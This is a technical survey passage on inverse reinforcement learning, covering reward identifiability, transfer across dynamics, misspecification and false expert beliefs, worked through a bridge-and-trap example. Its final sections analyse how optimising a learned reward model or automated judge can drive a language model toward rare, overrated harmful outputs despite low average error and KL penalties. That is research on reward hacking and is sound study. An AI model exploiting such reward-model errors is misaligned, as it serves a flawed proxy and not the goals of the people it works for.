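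*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a case in which the learner gets the reward exactly backwards. The environments have two states, and the expert earns 1 per step in the good one. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action slightly raises the chance of staying in the bad state. This pair of environments passes the rank test however small the effect is. Yet a reward that punishes the good state explains both experts almost perfectly, because their actions hardly matter. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, it leaves if it optimizes this reward. With a discount factor of g = 0.9, the agent loses about 4.8 in total discounted reward, which can be at most 10.

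Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by the principal angles between their sets of undetectable reward changes. At the fork, each expert confines the three unknown rewards to a plane in three-dimensional space. Both planes contain the direction in which all three rewards rise by the same amount, so the first principal angle is always zero. The second, the angle at which the planes cross, is about 25 degrees for p = 0.9 and p = 0.5, but about half a degree for p = 0.9 and p = 0.89. At such a small angle, a slight shift in either plane moves their intersection a long way.

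The main theorem covers experts whose noise keeps every action possible, and assumes that all policies visit every state with some minimum frequency. If both experts lose at most e under the learned reward, then the policy planned with that reward has, under any new dynamics, a regret of at most

e/(c·sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second principal angle and c depends on the noise model, the horizon and the size of the rewards. Changing the second bridge from p = 0.5 to p = 0.89 makes the angle's contribution to this bound about 2,000 times larger.

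The constant c makes the bound hard to use in practice. For maximum causal entropy experts, 1/c contains a factor of exp(2·R·β/(1−g)), where R is the largest absolute reward. With R = 1, β = 1 and g = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. A different entropy bonus avoids the exponential growth, but with either bonus the guarantee weakens as the expert becomes more reliable.

A single expert can be enough if the new environment is close to the old one. The largest principal angle measures how far apart the two environments' sets of undetected reward changes can be. The regret bound has one term for the error in fitting the expert and another that grows with the square of the sine of this angle and the square of the largest possible distance between rewards. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that even a tiny change in dynamics can completely reverse the ranking of policies,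 because they compare rankings regardless of the size of the rewards, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and measure how much value the learner loses.

An experiment tested the two-expert result in a grid with a north wind for one expert and an east wind for the other. The number of demonstrations per expert ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the probability that the wind moves the agent ranged from 0.01 to 1. Raising this probability increased the second principal angle, and the learned rewards then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with the effects of the actions rearranged.

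### Choosing where to watch the expert

If changing the environment is easier than obtaining demonstrations, the learner can choose where to watch the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with a fixed list of environments that share a reward but have different known dynamics. A driving simulator with adjustable road conditions would be an example. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an environment and observes m demonstrations there. The goal is to infer a reward that leads to low regret in every environment on the list. The expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known β, and the reward is linear in known features.

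The learner estimates the weights by adding up the min-max objectives from the previous section, one for each round. It leaves out directions that the chosen environment cannot reveal, so that random variation in the demonstrations does not move the estimate along them. As before, the curvature of the objective measures how much the learner can find out in each direction. A demonstration at the fork provides about 0.245 units of information at p = 0.9 and 0.249 at p = 0.5, but about different combinations of the three rewards.

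The algorithm starts with a warm-up phase, in which the learner cycles through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It needs this estimate because the curvature depends on the unknown weights. In the active phase, the learner computes an information gain for each environment, defined as the largest ratio, over all directions of the reward, of the information the environment would provide to the information already collected. It watches the expert in the environment with the highest gain, updates its estimate and repeats the calculation.

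If ten bridges have crossing probabilities from 0.81 to 0.90 and an eleventh has 0.5, cycling through them would devote one demonstration in eleven to the eleventh bridge. The active rule would eventually divide its demonstrations about equally between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, because demonstrations at these extremes are the most informative about how the bridge's lead changes with p. The cycling learner would need about 3.6 times as many demonstrations to estimate the difference between B and the trap as well as the active rule does.

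Villin and colleagues proved that after the warm-up, the regret in any environment is at most its information gain multiplied by a measure of the remaining statistical error. Each active round adds information where it is scarce, so the largest gain shrinks steadily. The worst regret on the list is then of order

D·k/(n·m),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here k is the number of reward directions that the environments on the list can reveal between them, and D is a multiple of k that increases when the demonstrations are noisy relative to the information they carry. Doubling the number of demonstrations thus roughly halves the bound. The result requires that the warm-up take up at most half the rounds and that m stay below a limit. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, whereas the corresponding bound for a learner that keeps cycling grows with the number of environments.

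For environments that are not on the list, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with n. This term comes from reward directions that matter in the new environment but that no environment on the list can reveal. For example, if every available bridge has p = 0.9, no number of demonstrations will distinguish B from the trap, so the learner may still walk into the trap when p = 0. Adding a single bridge with a different p would remove the second term for every value of p. Choosing better environments from the list can reduce only the first term, so the list itself must include environments that reveal the missing reward directions.

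Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose from ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations in total. The table shows the worst regret over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly diverse" lists, rewards transferred about equally poorly between all pairs of environments. In the "unevenly diverse" lists, some pairs were much more alike than others.

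| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Environment design, the earlier method from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looks for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. On the evenly diverse lists, most of the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing between them added little. On the unevenly diverse lists, the two-phase method had about 30 per cent less regret than cycling. A reward inferred in a single environment did worse under new dynamics than a policy that copied the expert's actions, so inferring a reward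 is not an advantage in itself.

The second experiment used lists of 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that cycling reached with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In such a maze the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

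In both experiments, the version without a warm-up did best, although the theorem does not cover it. The warm-up that the proof requires depends on the unknown reward, so the learner cannot calculate its exact length, and Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations. The simulated experts followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, which favoured the method, and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation. Updating the reward takes a lot of computation once the learner has used many environments, because it has to find an optimal policy for every one of them at each update.

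*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Guang-Yuan Hao and colleagues, gives guarantees for transfer from one source environment to one given target. These guarantees require the source data to cover the states and actions that matter in the target. Villin and colleagues contrast them with the guarantees for their active method, which has no such requirement. Coverage alone would not be enough at the fork, because demonstrations at p = 0.9 include every outcome that can occur at p = 0.5 but still do not reveal how bad the trap is.

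## What if the learner is wrong about the world or the expert?

So far, the learner has interpreted the expert's choices using a transition model that is accurate or has only small estimation errors. Suppose instead that the expert knows the bridge holds with probability 0.9, but the learner believes the probability is 0.5. The learner knows that the reward is 0.6 at A and 0 at the trap, and it infers from a noisy expert's choices that the bridge's expected reward is 0.3 higher than the road's. It then solves 0.5·r(B) − 0.6 = 0.3 and infers a reward of 1.8 for B instead of 1.

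This does no harm as long as the learner stays at the same fork and keeps its false belief. It values the bridge at 0.9, as the expert does, and crosses. But suppose it then reaches another bridge that it knows holds with probability 0.4. It values crossing at 0.4·1.8 = 0.72 and crosses, although crossing is really worth 0.4, which is 0.2 less than taking the road.

A learner that believes q infers a reward of 0.9/q for B, so it crosses every bridge with p above 2q/3. The correct threshold is 0.6. If q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.33 and the learner can lose almost 0.27. If q = 0.89, the learner can lose at most 0.007.

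A false belief about the discount factor has the same effect, because discounting shrinks a later reward just as risk shrinks an uncertain one. Suppose a safe tunnel reaches B one step later than the road reaches A. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 values the tunnel at 0.9, and a learner that assumes a factor of 0.5 again infers 1.8 for B. If a second tunnel takes two steps longer than the road, the learner values it at 0.25·1.8 = 0.45 and takes the road. The second tunnel is worth 0.81 to the expert, so the learner loses 0.21.

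### Defining robustness

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked which false assumptions an inference can tolerate. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes, and g the one that really produces the expert's behaviour. Each turns a reward function into a policy, and each includes a transition model and a discount factor. The learner observes the policy that g produces from the true reward, and it returns some reward from which f would produce the same policy. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

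f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

for all rewards R₁ and R₂ under consideration, where d is a distance between rewards. Three more conditions exclude special cases. Two rewards for which f gives the same policy must also lie within ε of each other, so that the learner would succeed if its assumptions were true. Every policy that g can produce must be one that f can produce, since otherwise no reward would explain the data. Finally, f and g must differ.

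An earlier definition by Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), considered only whether the two rewards have the same optimal policies, or whether they rank all policies in the same order, so it did not distinguish small errors from large ones. Measuring the ordinary straight-line distance between the rewards is no better, because a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

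The 2024 definition therefore uses a STARC distance, which compares rewards by how they rank policies. To compute it, we replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. We then scale both to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

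A small distance guarantees low regret. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing the first costs at most

U·(highest true value − lowest true value)·d,

where U is a constant and the two values belong to the best and worst policies. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always allows a large loss for some pair of policies.

### Any error can be too much

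Under this definition, even an arbitrarily small error in the transition model for a single state and action rules out ε-robustness. Skalse and Abate proved this for any ε below 0.5 and any behavioural model that is unaffected by S'-redistribution, as all the standard ones are. Using potential shaping, they proved the same for any error in the discount factor, provided that actions have some effect on the next state. The discount-factor result matters in practice because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

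The proofs use the ambiguity described in the previous section. The true reward may contain a large component that cancels out in the expert's world but not in the learner's model of it.

A wrong inverse temperature β, by contrast, is harmless, but only if the learner infers the whole reward from behaviour. If the expert has β = 1 and the learner assumes β = 2, it infers a lead of 0.15 for the bridge instead of 0.3. Every other difference in value also halves, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the learner already knows that A is worth 0.6 and the trap 0, however, it infers 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83, for B. At a bridge with p = 0.65, it then values crossing at 0.54, less than A's 0.6, so it takes the road and loses 0.05 in value.

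Even when the model is right, small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. At β = 1, an expert who prefers the bridge by 0.01 crosses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who prefers the road by 0.01 crosses the bridge 49.75 per cent of the time. Their two rewards are 1 apart, which is the maximum distance. Skalse and Abate show that fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't prevent this, since a large reward can still give the expert almost no reason to prefer one action over another.

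### How much depends on the distance and the worst case

This last example also shows a limitation of the STARC distance. Confusing the two rewards causes a loss of at most 0.01 at the fork, but the distance is 1 because it compares the loss with the gap between the best and the worst policy, and that gap is also only 0.01. A learner can ignore such errors if only the absolute loss matters.

The result for dynamics relies on unbounded rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, mistaking a p of 0.9 for 0.89 changes the bridge's lead by at most 0.01, so a learner that infers a lead of 0.3 still chooses correctly. If it inferred a lead of only 0.005, the true lead could be −0.005. The STARC distance would then be 1, but the loss would be only 0.005.

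Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition is worst-case, so a single pair of rewards can violate it even if most pairs are harmless. They suggest restricting the analysis to a set of plausible rewards. The error then stays within ε with probability at least 1−δ, provided that the true reward belongs to this set with probability 1−δ, the learner always returns a member of the set when one fits the data, and the model is ε-robust on the set.

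Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, obtained a much more reassuring bound by measuring lost value instead. In their setting, an optimal expert acts in an environment whose dynamics differ from the learner's. The learner knows only its own dynamics. Among the policies that visit each state as often as the expert did, it chooses the most random one, and this calculation also yields a reward. Compared with a learner that had watched the expert act optimally in the learner's own environment, it loses at most

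2·g·Rmax·d/(1−g)²,

where d is now the largest total variation distance between the two transition models and Rmax is the largest absolute reward. If g = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and d = 0.01, the bound is 1.8. This is also what the two-error guarantee in the first section gives for the regret from dynamics errors alone. Viano and colleagues proved that their bound is tight. They suggest using it to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment has to be. To keep the loss below 0.1 with these numbers, d would have to be about 0.0006.

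The bound requires rewards that are limited in size and depend only on the state. Some policy in the learner's environment must also reproduce the expert's state frequencies. This is impossible at the fork, because an expert at p = 0.9 reaches B nine times for each fall into the trap, while a learner at p = 0.89 reaches it about eight times, however often it crosses. Even where the bound applies, it covers only the learner's policy in its own environment, not whether the reward would work elsewhere, which Skalse and Abate's distance is meant to measure.

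Viano and colleagues also considered training a reward in one environment and using it in another, but found that choosing a training environment that recovers the expert's true aims requires knowing the expert's dynamics. Their algorithm therefore trains the learner to match the expert's state frequencies under the most adverse dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own. In finite and continuous test environments, it performed more stably than the standard method when the learner's dynamics differed from the expert's.

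### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

A learner that is unsure of the dynamics can also try to infer them from the same demonstrations as the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, distinguish three unknowns: the reward, the real dynamics, and the dynamics that the expert believes in. The probability of a demonstration is a product over its steps of

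π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a).

The first factor is the expert's policy, which depends on the reward and on the expert's beliefs. The second depends only on the real dynamics. The algorithm first estimates the dynamics by counting transitions. It then repeatedly solves for the expert's policy and adjusts all the unknowns to make the demonstrations more probable.

If the expert's beliefs are accurate, the expert's choices contain information about transitions that the learner has never seen. For example, an expert who avoids a short cut through a forest gives the learner evidence that the forest is hard to cross. Herman and colleagues tested this idea on a map made from a satellite image, where a move in the chosen direction succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest. To predict the expert well, their method needed far fewer demonstrations than a learner that first estimated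 the dynamics by counting transitions and then inferred the reward. Their method also learned a more accurate transition model and did better on a second map.

The method needs no data beyond the demonstrations, so it relies on assumptions instead. In the experiment, the simulated expert had access to the true dynamics, and the learner correctly assumed this. All forest squares shared the same transition probabilities, as did all open squares, and the reward was a weighted sum of only two features.

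In the fork, the data are not enough if the learner sees the expert's choices but not where the bridge leads. With r(A) = 0.6 and a reward of 0 for the trap, the learner can infer only that p·r(B) = 0.9. It can't distinguish p = 0.9 and r(B) = 1 from p = 0.5 and r(B) = 1.8. If it considers only these two explanations and gives each a probability of one half, its average estimates are p = 0.7 and r(B) = 1.4.

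| Explanation | p | B | Value of this bridge | Value of a bridge with known p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Separate averages | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The bridge is worth 0.9 under both explanations, but a planner that uses the averages values it at 0.98. If the learner also had a third route worth 0.95, this planner would still cross and lose 0.05 whichever explanation was right. The two estimates are negatively correlated, because a safer bridge requires a smaller reward at B to explain the same behaviour. The expected value is

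E[p·B] = E[p]·E[B] + Cov(p, B) = 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.9.

Planning with the mean reward is therefore correct only when the dynamics are known or their errors are independent of the errors in the reward. In the bridge example, if p is known to be 0.4, planning with the mean reward correctly gives 0.56, the mean of the two values, and the learner takes the road.

Separate error ranges for p and B cause a similar problem. If the learner knows only that p is between 0.5 and 0.9 and B is between 1 and 1.8, the bridge could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1.62. A cautious planner would take the road, although both explanations favour the bridge by 0.3. To avoid this, the learner has to keep each reward paired with the dynamics used to infer it, and average each policy's value over the pairs. In longer tasks this is harder than ordinary planning, because averaging the transition models into one usually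 gives the wrong values.

### When the expert has false beliefs

If the expert's beliefs are accurate, the learner can resolve the ambiguity by recording what happens at the bridge. But recorded outcomes reveal only the real dynamics, which the expert may be wrong about. Suppose the bridge really holds with probability 0.9, the expert believes the probability is 0.5, and the learner infers a lead of 0.3 from the expert's choices. The correct reward for B is then 1.8, but a learner that uses the real probability infers 1. The learner therefore needs the expert's beliefs to interpret the expert's choices, and it needs the real dynamics to plan its own.

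Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate these beliefs from tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. If the rewards are 0.6 at A, 1 at B and 0 in the trap, a noisy expert with β = 1 who crosses 47.5 per cent of the time values the bridge 0.1 less than the road. The expert therefore believes that p is 0.5, and the learner can use that estimate to interpret choices in tasks with unknown rewards. For longer tasks, the algorithm looks for the transition model that makes the expert's actions most probable, with the expert's action values constrained to follow from that model and the known rewards.

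One known task is often not enough, because the learner can explain almost any action by assuming the expert expects it to lead straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals make this explanation less plausible. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the expert's beliefs to outcomes that some available action could really produce. Their method assumes the beliefs stay fixed and the learner knows the real dynamics or can learn them separately.

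In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to recover the reward of an expert with false beliefs, but estimating the beliefs first and then using them in IRL succeeded. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. Reddy and colleagues' method can in principle also work without known rewards, but they found that the beliefs are then usually too difficult to identify.

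Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though they underestimated gravity, and the model that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game. An assistant used this model to work out where each player was trying to go, then chose the control that would get there in the real game. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

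The study supports the idea that false beliefs explain some human errors, but it did not test whether the learner could recover a player's reward. Nobody knows what the players believed, so the evidence for the estimated model is indirect. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. In continuous tasks such as this one, the estimated beliefs had at most seven parameters.

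### Telling goals from mistakes

False beliefs are only one reason experts fail to do what is best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it knows nothing about how the expert turns goals into actions. They call this unknown process the planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes all of the expert's biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward.

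Every reward is compatible with some planner, since a planner could produce the observed policy whatever the reward. The learner therefore can't infer anything about the reward, even if it knows the expert's policy and the environment completely. Whatever policy the learner then follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible regret. At the fork, the expert may have wanted whichever of the road and the bridge the learner doesn't take. Tossing a coin halves the largest expected regret, which is the best any policy can do.

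Preferring simple explanations of the expert's behaviour favours degenerate ones over realistic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any compatible pair determines the expert's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. If the expert always crosses, they are a planner that crosses whatever the reward, with a reward of zero; a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for crossing; and a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for crossing. A realistic description of a person is longer because it also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes.

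If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, the negative of that reward also explains it when paired with a planner that does the opposite of what its reward recommends. The reversal adds only a few instructions to the program. At the fork, an expert who crosses the bridge 57.4 per cent of the time prefers the bridge by 0.3 if β is 1, but the road by 0.3 if β is −1. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless does not cover a wrong sign.

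More data doesn't help, because the reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour as the correct one in every environment. In this respect the problem is worse than the ambiguity between B and the trap, which the learner can resolve by watching the expert at a second bridge. The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the argument about compatibility. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their conclusion to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

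They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, because it can't derive these from observation alone. The standard behavioural models all include such an assumption, that the expert is trying to maximise the reward. The theorem shows that behaviour can't confirm these models, not that they are wrong.

Later work tries to avoid the problem by adding information. Reddy and colleagues, for example, use known tasks, where someone has to tell the learner what the expert wants. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate describe a similar attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps but ran into significant practical difficulties. Other researchers build known human tendencies, such as risk aversion or a disproportionate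 preference for immediate rewards, into the behavioural model. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found experimentally that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the reward, but that making the model more accurate reduces them. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, which allow a large error however small the misspecification is.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the expert had. If the road was closed, crossing the bridge reveals no preference, but a learner that doesn't know about the closure will infer that the bridge is better. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

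### Experts whose losses have a known limit

Another option is to assume only a limit on how much value the expert loses, without assuming why the loss occurs. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, combine an optimal expert with others whose losses have known upper limits. Suppose the optimal expert always crosses the bridge and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bridge's lead over the road is then between 0 and 1. If a second driver always takes the road and loses at most 0.4, the lead can't exceed 0.4.

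A suboptimal expert adds information only by taking actions that the optimal expert avoids, so a second driver who always crosses would add nothing. The tighter the limit on the suboptimal expert's loss, the more the learner finds out from these actions. Poiani and colleagues also proved that estimating the smaller feasible set is statistically harder than estimating the feasible set for a single expert. Sampling every state and action equally often is still the best possible method, up to logarithmic factors, if the suboptimal experts are close enough to optimal.

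*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. The learner keeps every reward under which each demonstrator's loss stays within the declared limit. Suppose a driver crosses the bridge 90 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.03 on average. If the bridge is better by w, the driver loses 0.1·w, so w is at most 0.3. If the road is better by w, the driver loses 0.9·w, so w is at most 0.033. A second driver who crosses 99 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.003 would reduce the road's maximum advantage to about 0.003. The learner could then be almost certain that the bridge is at least as good as the road, without having watched an optimal driver.

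One of the paper's theorems limits how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward that the learner keeps. This limit approaches zero if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their declared losses are small. Another theorem doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator if the declared limits exclude every reward under which the optimal policy would do badly. In some cases where the first limit becomes arbitrarily small, the error doesn't shrink for maximum entropy IRL or for methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators. Maximum likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to frequent actions, even when those actions are mistakes.

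These guarantees depend on the declared limits being true. If the learner assumes the first driver loses at most 0.01 instead of 0.03, it concludes that the bridge leads by at most 0.1 and excludes the true reward. Other rewards still fit, so the learner gets no warning.

### Experts who are still learning

The expert may also get better while the learner is watching. Suppose a traveller with β = 1 at first believes the bridge holds with probability 0.5 and later finds out that the probability is 0.9. The traveller's crossing rate rises from 47.5 to 57.4 per cent. If the learner pools equal numbers of early and late trips, it infers a lead of about 0.1 for the bridge instead of 0.3. If only a tenth of the trips are early, it infers about 0.26.

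Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what a learner can infer from such an expert. The expert sees the rewards, but the learner sees only the states and actions. In their first model, they assume nothing about how the expert learns except that its average regret per step approaches zero. The learner can then do almost as well as the expert by treating the expert's most recent action in each state as the best one. If there is only one state and rewards are between 0 and 1, the learner's total regret exceeds the expert's by at most 1.

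The learner can't guarantee more than that, because an expert who always crosses the bridge doesn't reveal how much better the bridge is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that knowing the best action may not be very useful in practice, because a reward also has to work in other environments.

In their second model, the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and its estimates of the action values gradually converge to the truth. The learner counts how often the expert has taken each action and computes the values that would explain these frequencies. This gives the rewards up to a constant in single-state problems, and the action values up to a constant in each state in longer tasks. If the expert's total estimation error grows no faster than √T over T steps, the learner's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks towards zero as later data outweigh the expert's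 early mistakes. The guarantee is weak for actions the expert rarely takes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not prove that either the learner's predicted action probabilities or its regret also converges at this rate. They conjecture that a suitable algorithm could achieve both.

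## Does an accurate reward model make planning safe?

Planning with a reward model, which is a learned reward function, can go badly even when the model is almost always right on its training data, because the planner may choose actions that rarely appear in those data. This can happen even if the learner makes none of the mistakes described in the previous section.

Suppose 99 per cent of the reward data at the fork concern the bridge and 1 per cent concern the road. The reward model correctly values the bridge at 0.9 but values the road at 1 instead of 0.6. Its average error on the data is only 0.01·0.4 = 0.004, but a planner that relies on it always takes the road and loses 0.3, the largest possible loss when choosing between these two routes.

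Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call low average error combined with high regret an error-regret mismatch. They assume that the planner knows the true dynamics and finds the best policy for the learned reward, so any regret comes from the reward model. They express errors as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and regret as a fraction of the gap in value between the best and worst policies. A data distribution gives the share of the data on each state-action pair. The distribution is safe for an average error a and a regret limit L if every reward model with average error at most a leads to regret below L.

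### How small the average error has to be

According to the first theorem, if the data distribution gives every state-action pair positive probability, then for any regret limit, a small enough average error makes the distribution safe. This is because the error at every pair must approach zero as the average error does.

Fluri and colleagues also worked out how small is small enough. The distribution is safe if

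a < ((1−g)/√2) · (range of values / range of rewards) · c · L,

where c is the share of the data on the least covered pair. To see why, note that a pair with share c adds c times its own error to the average, so the errors at all pairs together add up to at most a/c. The chosen policy looks at least as good as the best one under the learned reward. Any true loss must therefore come from the reward errors, weighted by how much more or less often the chosen policy visits each pair than the best policy does. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1−g), so the two lists of visit counts are at most √2/(1−g) apart in straight-line distance. Multiplying this by a/c bounds the loss in units of the reward range, and the condition above keeps that bound below L.

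Suppose there are 10,000 state-action pairs, each with an equal share of the data, and we allow a regret of 0.1. Then c = 0.0001. In the most favourable case, the best policy earns the highest reward at every step and the worst policy earns the lowest. The range of values is then 1/(1−g) times the range of rewards, so the discount factor cancels and

a < 0.0001·0.1/√2 ≈ 0.000007.

The reward model's average error must therefore be no more than 7 millionths of the reward range. If the best and worst policies differ by only a tenth as much, the limit drops to 0.7 millionths. Uneven data lower the limit further.

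A better proof could relax this limit by a factor of √2 at most, as the fork shows. The fork has only one decision, so discounting plays no part, and values and rewards have the same range, 0.3. With 1 per cent of the data on the road and L = 1, the formula limits the average error to 0.0071, or 0.0021 in units of reward. The smallest error that can mislead the planner raises the road's value from 0.6 to 0.9, which makes the two routes look equally good. The average error is then 0.003, which is √2 times the limit.

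### When no dataset is safe

In practice, a designer is more likely to settle for an achievable average error and hope it is low enough. Fluri and colleagues proved that a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a fraction a of the data.

The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, where it assigns the highest true reward. Under this model, the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal. The model is wrong on less than a fraction *a* of the data, and never by more than the full range of the reward, so its average error is below *a*.

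If there are at least 1/a such bad policies and no two of them visit the same pair, every data distribution is unsafe. Suppose a hundred separate paths lead from the fork into the trap. However we distribute the data, at least one path gets no more than 1 per cent of them, and a reward model with an average error of 0.01 can make that path look best. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots are in a similar position because they can give a harmful answer in countless styles. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space will hardly ever appear in the training data, so a reward model can overrate it while barely increasing its average error.

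Planning without a penalty also has an exact test, a list of linear inequalities that the data distribution must satisfy. At the fork, they require each route to make up more than a fraction a of the data. The bridge needs coverage too, because underrating it would also mislead the planner. In general, the inequalities depend on the true reward, the dynamics and the set of bad policies, so a learner that lacks this information can't use them.

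These are worst-case results, because a single misleading reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how much such failures explain the errors people see in practice. They call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

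### Staying close to a reference policy

A common precaution is to penalise the planner for departing from a reference policy known to behave acceptably. The planner then maximises the learned reward minus λ times a measure of the departure, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference policy.

Fluri and colleagues proved that, with full coverage and a small enough reward error, the resulting policy beats the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already the best choice once the true reward includes the penalty. But for any fixed penalty strength, some distributions remain unsafe. This negative result also covers the usual way of training language models, in which the reward model learns from comparisons of the reference policy's outputs. In that setting, the distribution is unsafe if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy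 is sufficiently unlikely to give.

Rare actions are a problem because the penalty grows much more slowly than the possible reward error. Switching entirely to an action that the reference policy takes with probability q incurs a penalty of λ·log(1/q). If the data come from the reference policy, the reward model can overestimate that action's reward by a/q without exceeding an average error of a. With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.01, an action with q = 0.001 has a penalty of 0.69 and a possible error of 10. At q = 0.000001, the penalty is 1.38 and the possible error is 10,000.

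Limiting the learned reward to between 0 and 1 helps, because the optimal penalised policy can then multiply an action's probability q by at most exp(1/λ), or about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. An action with q = 0.000001 then stays below about 2 per cent, but one with q = 0.001 can still get most of the probability.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple model of this second case. A language model usually gives a good output with a true reward of 0, and otherwise gives one of several bad outputs with a true reward of −1. A cheap automated judge scores the good output correctly but overrates the bad ones. Suppose the bad outputs have a total probability of 0.001 and the judge scores each of them 1. The judge's mean squared error is then only 0.004, but after optimisation with λ = 0.1, the model gives a bad output about 96 per cent of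 the time.

Their main theorem separates the two causes of this failure. The regret, with the penalty included, is at most

(1/(2λ)) · coverage factor · variance of the reward error on the data.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after optimisation and its share of the data, whether the optimisation is for the learned reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. In the example, the error variance is about 0.004 but the coverage factor is about 960, so the bound on regret is 19, while the actual regret is about 1.6. A small error variance therefore guarantees little if optimisation makes rare outputs a thousand times more common.

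### Which measure of distance?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a case where even a very strict limit on KL divergence gives no protection. This case requires the reward error to be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows.

Suppose that under the reference policy, errors above t have probability 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion times. A new policy that produces them once in a thousand times raises the average learned reward by at least about 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million times raises it by as much, at a divergence of only about 0.00003. The average learned reward can therefore rise by any amount at a negligible divergence, while the true reward stays about the same.

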